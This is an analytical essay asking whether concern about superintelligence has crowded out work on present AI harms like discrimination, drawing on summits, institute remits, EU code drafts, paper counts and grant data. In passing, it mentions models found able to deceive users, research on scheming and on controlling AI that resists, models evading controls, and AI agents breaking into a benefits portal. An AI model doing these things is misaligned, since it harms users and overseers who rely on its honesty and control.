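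France called its February 2025 meeting the AI *Action* Summit. This time, people worried about extreme risks complained of neglect. Transformer's *Leaked* reported that a draft of the closing statement barely mentioned AI's risks and that experts considered it a wasted opportunity. Fifty-eight countries, the European Union and the African Union signed the final statement, which was about inclusive and sustainable AI (Business Standard, 2025). The United States and Britain refused. The British government said the statement lacked practical clarity on global governance and did not do enough to address national security.

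India's AI Impact Summit in February 2026 had 600,000 recorded participants. Ninety countries endorsed its declaration (India's Ministry of External Affairs, 2026), including the two that had refused in Paris. The declaration covers access to computing, economic growth, scientific research, skills and energy efficiency, mostly through voluntary platforms and guidelines. It does not mention human rights or discrimination, and it does not contain the word "risk".

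Amnesty International's *AI Impact Summit failed to rein in destructive practices of governments* (2026) contrasts the summit's rhetoric with what Amnesty sees as the Indian state's authoritarian use of AI. JURIST's *India AI Impact Summit draws criticism* (2026) reports that Amnesty's examples of harmful AI included predictive policing, biometric surveillance and automated welfare administration. In *India's AI Summit Could Prove to be New Delhi's Lost Opportunity*, Sinha (2026) argues that France and India both treated their summits as trade events meant to attract private investment. He cites an Internet Freedom Foundation analysis of the Indian programme, which found that the theme of "democratising" AI had not created more space for privacy, non-discrimination or other rights.

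These two summits are a useful test of the crowding-out claim. If superintelligence had been crowding out discrimination, attention to discrimination should have grown once superintelligence became less prominent. Instead, the attention went to investment and national ambition. Alanoca and Okolo (2026), in *What got lost in the global AI summit circuit?*, write that societal impact was never central to the series and now seems to have been sidelined completely. They also say that the AI ethics and safety communities both now rely on events outside the official programme.

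The test is imperfect because the turn towards deregulation, most visibly in the United States, made both agendas less welcome. In a different political climate, a summit that dropped existential risk might have taken up discrimination instead. Still, removing existential risk from a programme clearly isn't enough to get present harms onto it.

### The claim of a visibility gap

*Mapping the individual, social, and biospheric impacts of Foundation Models* (Domínguez Hernández, Katell and colleagues, 2024) broadens the complaint about Bletchley. It argues that there is a "visibility gap" between the harms researchers have documented and the speculative risks that prominent governance initiatives prefer to discuss. Its main examples are Bletchley and the Hiroshima process, through which the G7 countries agreed a code of conduct for AI developers in October 2023.

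To show what these initiatives were missing, the researchers reviewed academic work on the risks of large general-purpose models. They found 64 papers by following citations from a core set and 114 by searching databases. Eleven papers appeared in both groups, leaving 167 in total. The team extracted keywords from the abstracts, grouped them into 14 categories of risk, and sorted the categories by whether they affect individuals, society or the natural world. A substantial share of the papers dealt with bias and discrimination.

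This is decent evidence of what worried researchers, but it does not measure what governance efforts covered. Domínguez Hernández and colleagues did not apply their 14 categories to summit programmes, declarations or codes of conduct, and they excluded non-academic sources from the review. Their account of governance therefore rests on general description and on other critics. The list of roundtables at Bletchley supports that account reasonably well. The Hiroshima code fits it less well, because the risks developers were expected to address included harmful bias, discrimination and threats to human rights as well as weapons and self-replicating models.

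Even a properly measured gap would not prove displacement, because officials might have ignored most of the 14 categories if nobody had been talking about extinction. A stronger study would code governance documents from before and after spring 2023 with the same categories and check whether the documented harms received less attention afterward.

### Britain's institute drops bias

The British government presented its AI Safety Institute at Bletchley as having a wide remit, promising in a press release that the institute would look at "the range of risks posed by AI". The founding plan included tests for biased outputs and systemic discrimination, along with dangerous capabilities, security and loss of control. The institute did some of this work, and reported early findings in February 2024 that models could deceive their users, produce biased results and give out harmful information despite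 their safeguards.

On 14 February 2025, three days after the Paris summit ended, the technology secretary Peter Kyle renamed the UK's AI Safety Institute the AI *Security* Institute. The government said the institute would concentrate on serious risks with security implications, such as chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, fraud and child sexual abuse, and would not focus on bias or freedom of speech. It would also set up a criminal misuse team with the Home Office. Kyle said the change would protect citizens from people who wanted to use AI against them and help the government "unleash AI and grow the economy". Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute objected to the explicit exclusion of bias.

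Kyle also insisted that the institute's work would not change, and its chair, Ian Hogarth, said that it had focused on security from the start. If so, the announcement mostly confirmed a choice that managers had already made. The institute kept its research on loss of control, which makes this one of the clearest cases of an institute narrowing its remit and dropping one agenda but not the other.

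It is less clear that one caused the other. The announcement hardly mentioned superintelligence, and its timing and reference to free speech suggest that ministers had the new American administration in mind. That June, Washington renamed its own AI Safety Institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation and told it to concentrate on demonstrable risks such as cyberattacks and biological weapons. In both countries, a link to national security seems to have protected work on extreme risks, while work on bias had no similar protection.

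People wrongly refused benefits probably lost little at first, because the institute tests the most capable models and would not have inspected the software that selected Universal Credit claims anyway. They could lose more if departments replace such programs with systems built on frontier models. Officials would then want to know whether the underlying model treats disabled claimants differently, but the government's best-equipped testing team would have no instruction to find out.

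### The EU's shrinking list

The European Union drafted its list of AI risks in public, which makes any displacement of near-term risks easier to trace. Independent experts appointed by the European Commission drafted a code of practice. Companies can sign it to show how they comply with the AI Act's duties on "systemic risk" from the most powerful general-purpose models.

| Version | Main list of systemic risks | Place of discrimination |
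|---|---|---|
| First draft, November 2024 | Cyberattacks; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks; loss of control; automated AI research; manipulation; large-scale discrimination | On the main list |
| Third draft, March 2025 | Cyberattacks; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks; loss of control; manipulation | On a secondary list of risks for possible consideration |
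| Final text, July 2025 | The same four | An example of a possible risk to fundamental rights |

The second draft, in December 2024, kept discrimination on the main list but narrowed it to illegal discrimination. When the third draft demoted it, several members of the European Parliament who had helped to negotiate the Act wrote to the Commission to protest that the assessment of risks to fundamental rights and democracy had become voluntary, contrary to what legislators had agreed. Reporters Without Borders withdrew from the drafting process because it thought the text did too little to protect reliable information.

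The drafters had a legal reason for moving discrimination, because the Act defines a systemic risk as one specific to the capabilities of the most advanced models, and much weaker software can also discriminate. But that definition also lists fundamental rights among the things a systemic risk may harm, so the drafters could also have defended leaving discrimination where it was.

The final text is a partial retreat. Companies that sign must consider whether their models could create systemic risks to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole, and the examples include discrimination and privacy. They must always analyse the four risks on the main list, but if they conclude that another possible risk, such as discrimination, isn't systemic, they don't have to analyse it further or test for it.

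The Act deals with discrimination mainly through duties on particular uses of AI. For example, before a public authority uses high-risk software to judge benefit claims, it must assess how this is likely to affect people's fundamental rights. It makes sense to place the duty there, because whether a ranking is unfair depends on the claimants and the rules of the benefit, which the company behind a general-purpose model may know nothing about. Unfortunately, the EU has postponed this and other high-risk duties, so the new checks meant to catch errors in advance do not yet apply, although discrimination and data protection law still do.

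Companies were pressing for a simpler code when its list of risks shrank from six items to four, and that pressure explains why discrimination and automated AI research lost their separate entries better than competition between them does. Automated AI research matters a great deal to people worried about superintelligence, and no new extreme risk took discrimination's place. On paper, this is still the strongest case of displacement in any of these institutions, because discrimination was dropped from the list while loss of control stayed.

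Lists like this one matter partly because they shape what researchers measure. *Whose Safety?* (2026), a study of 2,182 AI safety papers, argues that safety frameworks decide which evaluations get built. Most abstracts described what a model did, such as complying with a malicious request, rather than who was affected, and none named Black communities. Participant studies, audits documenting harm to Black communities and cases from deployed systems made up about 1 per cent or less of the evidence. Few papers dealt with catastrophic harm either, which surprised the researchers. Model outputs and attacks on models seem easier to study than workplace discrimination or catastrophic harm, and research on them may be taking effort from both.

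### Tests and reports put to other uses

Institutions built for extreme risks have also produced tools that help address other harms. In 2024 Britain's institute released Inspect, free software for running tests on AI models. The public collection of tests for Inspect includes BBQ, which checks whether a model relies on stereotypes when a question doesn't give it enough information. Researchers can use the institute's software to measure bias, even though the institute no longer focuses on bias itself.

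The institute's own staff have also studied harms far less severe than extinction. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report* of December 2025 included a survey of 2,028 people in Britain, a third of whom had used AI for emotional support or companionship in the previous year. The criminal misuse team works on fraud and child sexual abuse, which already have many victims.

The network of safety institutes that governments proposed in Seoul is another example. In 2025 its members ran a joint exercise, led by Singapore, to test whether models' safeguards worked in ten languages, including Telugu, Farsi and Kiswahili. The testers looked at privacy violations and ordinary crime as well as attempts to bypass safeguards. The results matter to people who use chatbots in these languages for everyday purposes, such as asking about a benefit.

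Incident reporting has spread in a similar way. The EU code requires companies to tell regulators about serious incidents involving their most powerful models, including deaths, cybersecurity failures and breaches of laws that protect fundamental rights. Discrimination can therefore trigger a report even though it isn't on the code's main list of risks. Companies must report a rights breach within 15 days, and serious disruption of critical infrastructure within two. But they can report only what they know about, and a claimant who never learns why they were refused is unlikely to complain to the model's developer.

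Proposals for outside auditors to check for loss of control seem to have borrowed from near-term governance, rather than the reverse. New York City began enforcing a law in July 2023 that requires independent bias audits of automated hiring tools, well before any government required audits of frontier models.

Most of these tools apply to general-purpose models, so they would help an office that gave claimants a chatbot more than one that ranked claims with an older statistical program. Safety institutes have little reason to examine programs of that older kind.

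### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. According to the Associated Press and other press reports, it covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. The accord is voluntary and no court can enforce it, though Trump called it "morally binding".

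These measures combine technical governance with decision-making inside the companies. A well-informed board committee might stop a dangerous training run. It might also delay a product that an auditor had found to be discriminatory, but only if someone had asked the auditor to check for discrimination. The accord's name suggests that such checks will not be the first priority.

The accord largely fails to assign responsibility for harm. An auditor or a board committee does not give an injured person a right to an explanation or to compensation, and the measures apply to the companies that signed, not to the offices, hospitals and employers that use their products. If an AI agent broke into a benefits portal and corrupted the records, the accord would not settle who owed the claimants their money.

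A comparison with 2023 makes it harder to blame the focus on superintelligence for these gaps. That July, less than two months after the extinction statement, seven AI companies made voluntary commitments to the Biden White House. The commitments included outside testing for biological and cyber risks as well as prioritising research on harmful bias, discrimination and privacy. Alarm about extinction was high in both years, but the governments were different. In July 2025 the Trump administration had called for removing references to misinformation and to diversity, equity and inclusion from the federal government's voluntary framework for managing AI risk. An administration with those priorities would probably have left discrimination out of the accord whatever it thought about superintelligence.

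## Effects on research and funding

There is no well-documented case of a donor moving money from near-term governance to work on superintelligence, although crowding out should be easiest to prove in funding, because a foundation can't spend the same grant twice. Research on AI safety has grown much faster than research on AI ethics since 2020, but ethics research has also grown, and conference places and donations increased over the same period.

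### Fixed and growing pools

Suppose a computer science department can pay for eight doctoral students, some of whom study how public bodies use software. A donor worried about superintelligence offers to pay for four more. If those four would otherwise have gone into physics, the department gains four safety researchers and near-term governance research loses nobody.

But perhaps two of the four would have studied benefits software if the donor hadn't offered a better stipend. Near-term governance would then lose two people without any cut to its budget. Or the department might switch two of its original eight places to safety to please the donor, and only this kind of loss would appear in its accounts.

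Conferences can also run short of places. Organisers can accept more papers, but the extra submissions need reviewers, who have limited time.

### How fast each field has grown

*Whose Safety?* gives the most useful counts. It drew its safety papers from the 69,290 papers accepted at ten leading AI conferences between 2020 and 2025. The researchers used a language model to classify each paper, based on its title and abstract, as mainly about ethics, safety, reliability or something else. They defined safety fairly narrowly, as work on aligning, interpreting or securing highly capable systems.

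| | 2020 | 2025 | Average growth per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety papers | 34 | 1,282 | 107% |
| Ethics papers | 318 | 1,213 | 31% |
| All accepted papers | 6,946 | 20,160 | 24% |

The number of papers the conferences accepted almost tripled, so the number of places was not fixed. If the number of ethics papers had grown only at the same rate, there would have been about 920 in 2025, roughly 290 fewer than there were. Safety papers took about 9 per cent of the extra places and ethics papers about 7 per cent, so most went to papers on other subjects.

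There is some sign that safety research is crowding out ethics research at the seven general conferences on machine learning and language processing. Ethics fell to 4.2 per cent of their papers in 2025, while safety reached 6.4 per cent. But ethics averaged about 4.1 per cent over all six years, so its share had risen and then lost part of the gain. The loss may still matter, because one per cent of the papers at these conferences in 2025 was nearly 200 papers.

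The timing fits displacement reasonably well. Safety papers at the ten conferences rose from 160 in 2023 to 580 in 2024, and then more than doubled. However, chatbots became widely used in the same period and gave researchers of every kind a new subject, so safety research might have surged even without alarm about extinction.

Much of this safety research also has little to do with superintelligence. Almost three-quarters of it concerns interpretability (the study of what happens inside a model), red-teaming (attacking a model to find its weaknesses), or training models to behave as intended. Only 28 of the 2,182 safety papers were mainly about controlling AI systems that might resist, detecting scheming, testing for dangerous capabilities, or biological risk. If ethics lost places to safety, it lost most of them to research on how current models work and misbehave. Some of that research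 would help an office that gives claimants a chatbot.

Leading conferences accepted 992 papers on responsible AI in 2023 and 1,278 in 2024, a rise of 28.8 per cent, according to the *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2025* (2025), part of an annual survey from Stanford University's institute for human-centred AI (HAI). This count can't separate the two fields, because "responsible AI" usually covers safety and security as well as fairness and privacy. Growth in safety papers could therefore hide a decline in papers on the other topics.

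### Separate communities

In *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, Roytburg and Miller (2025) studied collaboration among AI safety and ethics researchers. They started with 102,329 papers from twelve conferences between 2020 and 2025, and kept those that matched at least one of their keywords and that a language model classified as mainly about safety or ethics. Of the 6,442 papers left, 2,874 matched only safety keywords, 2,959 only ethics keywords, and 609 both.

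They then examined collaborations among authors with at least two of these papers and found that 83.1 per cent stayed within one field. They also reported that 5 per cent of papers accounted for more than 85 per cent of the connections between the fields. They concluded that the divide is structural and that the links across it depend on a few people.

However, collaboration patterns don't show whether safety research is drawing people away from ethics. If every safety researcher had come from physics and never worked with an ethicist, the two fields would be separate, but ethics would have lost nobody. If half of all ethics researchers moved into safety and kept writing with their old colleagues, the fields would look closely connected even though ethics had lost half its researchers. *Studying People to Study AI* (2026) lists four ways in which researchers in the two fields deal with each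 other: radical confrontation, disengagement, "compartmentalized coexistence" and critical bridging. Disengagement and compartmentalized coexistence would keep the fields apart without either taking anything from the other.

The 83.1 per cent figure may also overstate the separation. Of the 4,564 authors in the analysis, 2,328, or 51 per cent, matched both safety and ethics keywords across their papers, so Roytburg and Miller classed them as mixed. The main result seems to exclude these people or assign each of them to one side. Roytburg and Miller report that 73.5 per cent of safety researchers' collaborations were within their own field, compared with 68.2 per cent for ethics researchers. For every 100 links between two safety researchers, those percentages imply about 77 links between two ethics researchers and 36 between the fields. Links within a field are then 177 out of 213, or 83.1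 per cent, which matches the main result without a separate mixed group.

Most of the concentration of links between safety and ethics arises because a few researchers write with a great many people, which is common in science. In the detailed results, which concern authors rather than papers, the best-connected 5 per cent lay on 88.1 per cent of the shortest chains of co-authors between the two fields. When Roytburg and Miller shuffled the safety and ethics labels at random, the figure was still 86.4 per cent.

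Another test measured how many pairs of authors could be connected by a chain of five or fewer collaborations. Of the pairs with one ethics researcher and one safety researcher, 16.9 per cent were connected, against 21.5 per cent when the field labels were assigned at random. This is evidence of a real gap between the fields. But only 15.0 per cent of pairs within ethics were connected, an even lower share than between the fields, so part of the apparent divide may reflect how scattered ethics research is.

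All these results depend on the keywords. The safety list included "testing" and "validation", so a paper on testing hiring software for racial bias could easily count as mixed. When *Whose Safety?* reclassified the papers that appeared in both studies, it kept 81 per cent of the ethics papers in ethics but only 27 per cent of the safety papers in safety. Most of the others moved to reliability or general machine learning. Roytburg and Miller found the two fields almost equal in size, while *Whose Safety?*, with its narrower definition, found nearly twice as many ethics papers as safety papers over the six years.

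Both studies also left out journals, company reports and preprints, which researchers post online before peer review. Some influential safety research appears only in preprints or on company websites, and much of the research on how governments use software appears in law and public administration journals. Counting conference papers may therefore understate the research in both fields by an unknown amount.

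Roytburg and Miller's data could support a better test of displacement. Some of the mixed authors may do both kinds of work at once, while others may have left one field for the other. Putting each author's papers in date order would help distinguish the two groups. If many researchers had stopped writing about fairness in 2023 and started writing about alignment, near-term governance would have lost their time.

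### The work said to be squeezed

Counting ethics papers is an imperfect way to measure work on near-term governance, because many propose mathematical definitions of fairness that no public body has ever used. *Whose Safety?* also assigns each paper a main subject, so readers can count the work that is closer to what a welfare office needs.

| Main subject | Papers, 2020–2025 |
|---|---|
| Regulation and standards | 140 |
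| Audit methods, tools and access | 111 |
| Ways to contest a decision or obtain redress | 70 |
| Audits of algorithms for bias and other faults | 67 |
| Governance, policy and strategy for advanced AI | 28 |
| AI in the public sector | 25 |
| Anti-discrimination and rights law | 18 |
| Audits and outside evaluations of advanced AI | 13 |

These subjects account for 472 papers, about 0.7 per cent of everything the ten conferences accepted. Public-sector AI had only 25 papers in six years, while privacy had 949. The category most likely to contain machine ethics, "normative and philosophical foundations", had 313. That category also includes other philosophical work on AI, and its size doesn't show that philosophers would otherwise have studied procurement, though a critic of machine ethics could reasonably complain about the imbalance.

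The mix of topics in ethics research was fairly stable over the six years, with fairness at around 40 per cent and privacy at around 22 per cent. Governance therefore seems to have been a small part of ethics research before safety research took off. General machine-learning conferences rarely publish governance research. One likely reason is that they reward new methods, which a study of why officials ignore an audit, for example, is unlikely to contain.

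Displacement is more plausible inside AI companies, where one employer decides what researchers work on. *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (Strauss, Moure and colleagues, 2025) examined 1,178 papers on safety and reliability that five AI companies and six American universities published between January 2020 and March 2025. Company researchers increasingly concentrated on alignment and on testing models before release, while their attention to bias declined. Strauss and colleagues say that only academics now give attention to research on ethics and bias.

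Strauss and colleagues also searched titles and abstracts for subjects that matter once people are using a product, such as medicine, finance, misinformation and copyright. Only 4 per cent of the companies' papers on generative AI dealt with any of these, compared with 6 per cent of the universities'. The category closest to technical governance covered audits, disclosure and standards. They counted 7 company papers and 15 university papers in it, after dividing credit for each paper among its authors' institutions.

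Strauss and colleagues attribute companies' focus on alignment over bias to both commercial incentives and a philosophy of existential risk, which they say directs attention to the model itself and to speculative dangers. They trace alignment research back to that philosophy, but they don't test which cause matters more. Commercial incentives alone could explain the focus, since alignment makes a chatbot more pleasant to use, while a published study of its biases could be used in a lawsuit. The companies may also have continued to study bias without publishing the results. Strauss and colleagues note that public research output fell between 2023 and 2024, most steeply at Google DeepMind, possibly for competitive reasons.

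The practice of AI governance may be growing faster than research on it. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) reports that jobs in AI governance grew by 17 per cent in 2025, and that the share of businesses with no responsible-AI policy fell from 24 to 11 per cent. A business can have a policy without applying it, and 48 per cent of organisations said that budget constraints hindered them in implementing theirs. Still, this growth came while warnings about superintelligence were spreading, which is some evidence against the view that those warnings have drawn staff away from such work.

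### Grants for work on present harms

Swoboda and colleagues cited funding evidence against the distraction argument, mainly grants from two large American donors, the Ford and MacArthur foundations. The recipients were the Algorithmic Justice League, DAIR, and AI for the People, which works on technology and racial justice.

| Recipient and donor | 2019–2020 | 2021 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Algorithmic Justice League, from Ford | $0.41m | $0.57m over five years | $1.33m over three years |
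| Algorithmic Justice League, from MacArthur | – | – | $0.50m over two years |
| AI for the People, from Ford | – | $0.30m | – |
| AI for the People, from MacArthur | – | $0.20m over two years | $0.35m over two years |
| DAIR, from Ford | – | $1.00m over three years | $1.10m over two years |
| DAIR, from MacArthur | – | $1.00m over two years | – |

The grants rose from $3.07 million in 2021 to $3.28 million in 2023, a 7 per cent increase that was below American inflation over those two years. However, several of the later grants covered shorter periods. Ford's support for DAIR, for example, rose from about $330,000 a year to $550,000 a year. Ford made its 2023 grants to DAIR and the Algorithmic Justice League in August, well after the extinction statement, so alarm about extinction did not lead it to abandon either group.

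These figures can't show much more than that. Foundations often take months to approve a grant, so Ford may have chosen these grants before the alarm began. The sample is also small, with only three organisations, all of them prominent. They had just spent months in the news as critics of the extinction warnings, which might have attracted a donor who would turn down a less famous group that audits benefits software.

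On 1 November 2023, the day the Bletchley summit opened, ten American philanthropies pledged more than $200 million for work on present harms and on AI in the public interest. The timing suggests that attention to extreme risks may have helped bring this money forward. But the donors gave no timetable, and the pledge may include money they would have spent anyway.

Later pledges were larger. Current AI, a partnership launched at the Paris summit in February 2025, began with $400 million in commitments from governments, foundations and companies. It mainly aims to build AI that serves the public, for instance by opening up datasets, so only part of its work is governance. In October 2025 ten foundations pledged $500 million over five years to Humanity AI, a fund for work on subjects such as democracy, education and employment. Ford and MacArthur took part in both the 2023 pledge and Humanity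 AI, so adding the pledges together could count some money twice.

### Money for catastrophic risk

The largest known gift to the existential-risk side came from Vitalik Buterin, a founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, who gave it to the Future of Life Institute in 2021. In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, a critique of a leading argument that AI threatens humanity, Thorstad (2026) writes that the institute received over $600 million in 2024 to address existential risk from AI. That is the year *Politico* reported the gift. The date matters because a gift in 2024 might have been a response to public alarm, whereas in 2021 few people outside the field were discussing extinction through AI.

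This gift, worth about $665 million at the time, was almost 100 times the total of the Ford and MacArthur grants in the table. The comparison shows how unequal the two sides' resources can be, but exaggerates the difference because it sets one organisation's entire windfall against a few grants to three others. The institute also works on nuclear weapons and biotechnology, and didn't spend the money all at once.

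There is no sign that Buterin took the money from near-term governance. It came from a huge quantity of cryptocurrency that its creators had sent him unasked, and he gave another large part of that to COVID-19 relief in India. Without the institute, the money would more likely have gone to pandemic relief than to research on biased software.

Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving, has been the most important regular funder of AI safety research. In February 2025 it invited proposals for technical safety research and expected to spend about $40 million on them over five months. Most of its money comes from one couple, Dustin Moskovitz and Cari Tuna, and it also funds global health and farm animal welfare. When it spends more on AI safety, the money is more likely to come from those causes than from audits of benefits software, which were never among its main interests. This would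 still be crowding out, but it might take money from malaria prevention rather than near-term AI governance.

Donors on each side seem to have chosen their causes separately, as the researchers did. Ford and MacArthur came to AI through civil rights and social justice, and Open Philanthropy through an interest in preventing global catastrophes. A foundation that regards algorithmic discrimination as a civil-rights problem has little reason to pay for research on scheming models just because the news is covering extinction risk.

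### Where money and staff did move

The evidence that resources moved from near-term problems to superintelligence is somewhat better for public institutions than for private donors. Britain's AI Security Institute stopped studying bias while continuing to study loss of control, but the government did not announce moving any particular sum from one subject to the other.

In the United States, research on near-term AI problems has lost public money for reasons unrelated to superintelligence. In April 2025 the National Science Foundation, which funds much of the country's academic computer science, began cancelling grants for research on misinformation and on diversity, equity and inclusion. Research on biased software was vulnerable to these cuts for political reasons.

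AI companies have cut both kinds of work. Microsoft dismissed one of its AI ethics teams in March 2023, before the extinction warnings became prominent, while rushing to add OpenAI's models to its products. That July, OpenAI promised a fifth of the computing power it had then secured to a team working on how to control superintelligence, but it dissolved the team less than a year later. Jan Leike, one of the team's leaders, resigned and complained that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". Pressure to release products explains the cuts at both companies better than competition between ethics and safety does.

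Funding could still be shifting from near-term work to safety without outsiders noticing, because foundations rarely publish the applications they reject. Suppose a donor received twenty good proposals for bias audits in 2024 but funded ten instead of its usual fifteen, to support its first safety project. Its published grants would show the safety project and fewer audits, and outsiders could easily attribute the drop to a weak year for applications. The donor's staff would know the actual reason, so interviews with them would probably reveal more about displacement than another count of conference papers.

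## Dividing effort when measures are shared and when they conflict

A donor that pays for its first safety project by funding five fewer bias audits has crowded out those audits, but the decision may still be right if the project does more good than the audits would have. Some measures against superintelligence also help people whom AI harms today, so the donor may be able to avoid the choice, but other measures help one agenda at the other's expense.

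### What the next unit of effort would do

Economists would compare *marginal returns*, the good that one more unit of effort does on each agenda. The donor should move effort to the agenda where another unit does more good, until another unit would do equal good on either. Early units usually do the most good. The first engineer at a welfare office may discover that nobody logs the ranking program's decisions, while the fiftieth will probably find little that the others missed. The best division therefore often gives something to both agendas, even when one problem is much larger.

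Suppose that doubling the total effort on an agenda always does the same amount of good, however much effort it already receives. If the donor gives something to both agendas, the best division satisfies

w₁ ÷ (e₁ + x₁) = w₂ ÷ (e₂ + x₂)

Here 1 stands for superintelligence and 2 for near-term governance. For each agenda, e is the effort others already make, x is the effort the donor adds, and w is the good done by doubling the effort. The value of w depends on how likely the harm is, how severe it would be and how much of it the work can prevent.

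In an invented example, others already devote 60 units to superintelligence and 20 to near-term governance, and the donor has 100 more.

| Good done by a doubling (superintelligence : near-term governance) | New units for superintelligence | New units for near-term governance |
|---|---|---|
| 1 : 1 | 30 | 70 |
| 2 : 1 | 60 | 40 |
| 5 : 1 | 90 | 10 |
| 8 : 1 or more | 100 | 0 |

Near-term governance gets most of the new money in the top row, because others have neglected it, and none by the bottom row. People's estimates of the chance of extinction differ by much more than a factor of eight, so this method can't settle how to divide the money, but it shows what they would have to agree on first.

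It is also hard to say which agenda is more neglected. *Whose Safety?* found about as few conference papers on AI in the public sector as on extreme risks from AI. Each agenda has central topics that are neglected, so a donor should compare specific projects rather than the totals for the two fields.

Two people who agree on every probability may still divide the money differently. Bristow and colleagues associate AI safety research with utilitarian values, which favour protecting the greatest number of people, including future generations. They associate AI ethics research with giving priority to those who already bear the heaviest burdens. Someone with that priority would give a larger w to preventing wrongful benefit decisions, because the claimants are poor. Price's principle about disastrous failures is a reason not to set w at zero for superintelligence, but it doesn't determine how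 large w should be.

The total effort available may not be fixed either. Häggström (2024), in *On the troubled relation between AI ethics and AI safety*, points out that attention to one field may increase the total available to both. Near-term governance could then receive more effort even if its share fell.

### Measures that do both jobs

People who disagree about the size of the risks can sometimes still agree on a measure. Suppose there are 100 units of effort to divide between two equally weighted agendas, and each unit of specialised work produces one unit of progress. An even split gives each agenda 50 units of progress. A *shared measure* applies all 100 units of effort to both agendas at once, though usually less effectively than specialised work. If it is θ times as effective, where θ is between 0 and 1, each agenda gets 100θ units of progress. The shared measure therefore beats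 the even split when θ exceeds 0.5. At 0.7, for example, each agenda gets 70 units instead of 50.

Neither side has to change its view of the risks to accept this, since both agendas get more than 50. But the result assumes that the alternative is an even split. Someone who gives superintelligence nine-tenths of the weight would value spending the whole budget on it at 90, and a shared measure of strength 0.7 at only 70. That person has a reason to support the shared measure only if they can't get the whole budget, which is usually the case in politics.

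A measure can also serve one agenda much better than the other. Suppose each unit of effort put into an audit scheme is worth 0.9 units of direct work on superintelligence and 0.2 units of direct work on near-term governance. Compared with splitting 100 units evenly between the two agendas, putting them all into the scheme raises the total from 100 to 110 but cuts near-term governance from 50 to 20. If the first units of work on each agenda do the most good, that loss may well outweigh the gain for superintelligence. People who work on wrongful decisions could fairly call this crowding out, even though the scheme officially serves both agendas.

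Nobody has measured θ for a real policy, but some policies clearly serve both near-term and long-term concerns better than others. Whistleblower protection probably serves both best. If legislators write it broadly, the same law can shield an employee who reports that a model evaded its controls and one who reports that a product discriminates. California's SB 53, however, protects staff who report catastrophic risks from frontier models, so an employee who finds that benefits software ranks disabled claimants too low has to rely on other laws.

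*Incident reporting* can also serve both agendas through one office and one database, provided claimants and advice workers, as well as developers, can file reports.

Some people who reject the focus on superintelligence also support these two measures. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that AI will spread gradually, as electricity did, and that people can keep control of it. They list incident reporting and whistleblower protection among the policies that would help however AI develops.

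*Outside audits* are only partly shareable. Auditors of every kind need access, independence and protection from lawsuits. Bristow and colleagues cite an open letter as an example of cooperation between the camps. It asks for a "safe harbor", meaning legal protection for independent researchers who test AI systems in good faith. The tests themselves have less in common. Checking whether a program treats disabled claimants unfairly requires claim records and a good knowledge of the benefit rules, while checking whether a model might resist control requires access to the model's workings and skill in provoking dangerous behaviour. It makes sense to campaign together for the right to audit and then pay for the two kinds of test separately.

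*Liability* is better suited to present harms. Sætra and Danaher (2023) note in *Resolving the battle of short- vs. long-term AI risks* that it can compensate victims and deter risky behaviour. After an extinction there would be no one left to compensate, and even a much smaller catastrophe could cost more than any company owns. Fear of lawsuits would still encourage companies to prevent lesser accidents, such as break-ins by their AI agents, and some of those precautions might also prevent a worse accident.

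*Expertise in government* could help almost any part of either agenda. Baum (2018), in *Reconciliation Between Factions Focused on Near-Term and Long-Term Artificial Intelligence*, argues that near-term policy work creates demand for officials who understand AI, who would then be available to deal with more advanced systems. He recommends permanent posts as well as temporary fellowships. He admits that governments will struggle to match private salaries, and hopes that some experts will accept less money out of a sense of duty. A sense of duty seems a weak basis for staffing a regulator. Even if a regulator has enough experts, its managers may assign them all to the most powerful models. Bristow and colleagues suggest giving different teams in one institution responsibility for different concerns, which would help if each team also had its own budget.

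An article in Lawfare argues that many steps against short-term harms are also important first steps in regulating advanced AI. This is true of reporting systems and rights of access, but less true of a right to appeal a refused benefit, which is worth having even if it does nothing to control a more powerful system.

### Agreeing without sharing reasons

Shared measures need support from both camps, and researchers have proposed several ways to win it. In *Beyond Near- and Long-Term*, Prunkl and Whittlestone would start by describing the disagreement more precisely. Researchers would ask separately how advanced the AI is, how soon its effects would come, how large those effects could be and how well anyone understands them, instead of calling a concern near-term or long-term.

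Separating the questions would have helped in a dispute between the AI researcher Oren Etzioni and the philosopher Nick Bostrom, whose book *Superintelligence* (2014) made the danger widely known. Etzioni cited a survey in which experts did not expect superhuman AI soon. But Bostrom's argument did not depend on it arriving soon, and their actual disagreement was about whether work on the problem was worthwhile yet. Separating the questions also draws attention to topics that don't clearly belong to either camp, such as whether injustice caused by today's software could make inequality permanent. Häggström would drop the phrase "long-term", because many forecasts of transformative AI have shortened from decades to less than ten years.

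Sætra and Danaher recommend a standard risk management tool, a matrix that places each risk by its likelihood and impact. In their illustration, runaway AI is unlikely but would be disastrous, while bias is almost certain but has a smaller overall impact. An organisation can then tolerate a risk, treat it, transfer it to someone else, or end the activity that causes it. Recognising a risk therefore doesn't commit anyone to spending money on it. A critic of the focus on superintelligence could include the risk of extinction in the matrix and still argue for tolerating that risk for now.

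The matrix doesn't show how much of each risk further work could remove or how much work others are already doing, and a donor needs to know both. Sætra and Danaher acknowledge that critics who regard talk of existential risk as a cover for a sinister agenda are unlikely to place that risk on the matrix.

In *Bridging near- and long-term concerns about AI*, Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh (2019) give each camp a selfish reason to take the other's work seriously. People worried about advanced AI should care about today's policies and research directions because these could affect what is possible later. People worried about present harms could use the other camp's forecasting and contingency planning. For example, a standard for keeping logs will be cheap to change now and expensive once every ministry has bought software that follows it. Price thinks limited money strengthens the case for a joint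 approach, which would reduce inefficient specialisation.

In *Bridging the Gap*, Stix and Maas (2021) propose an "incompletely theorized agreement", an idea from constitutional law in which people agree on what to do without having to agree on why. They recommend it when a disagreement is unlikely to end soon and the practical problem is urgent, and they cite the Universal Declaration of Human Rights as one precedent. Under such an agreement, a trade union could support an audit law to protect claimants, and an AI safety group could support the same law to catch dangerous models.

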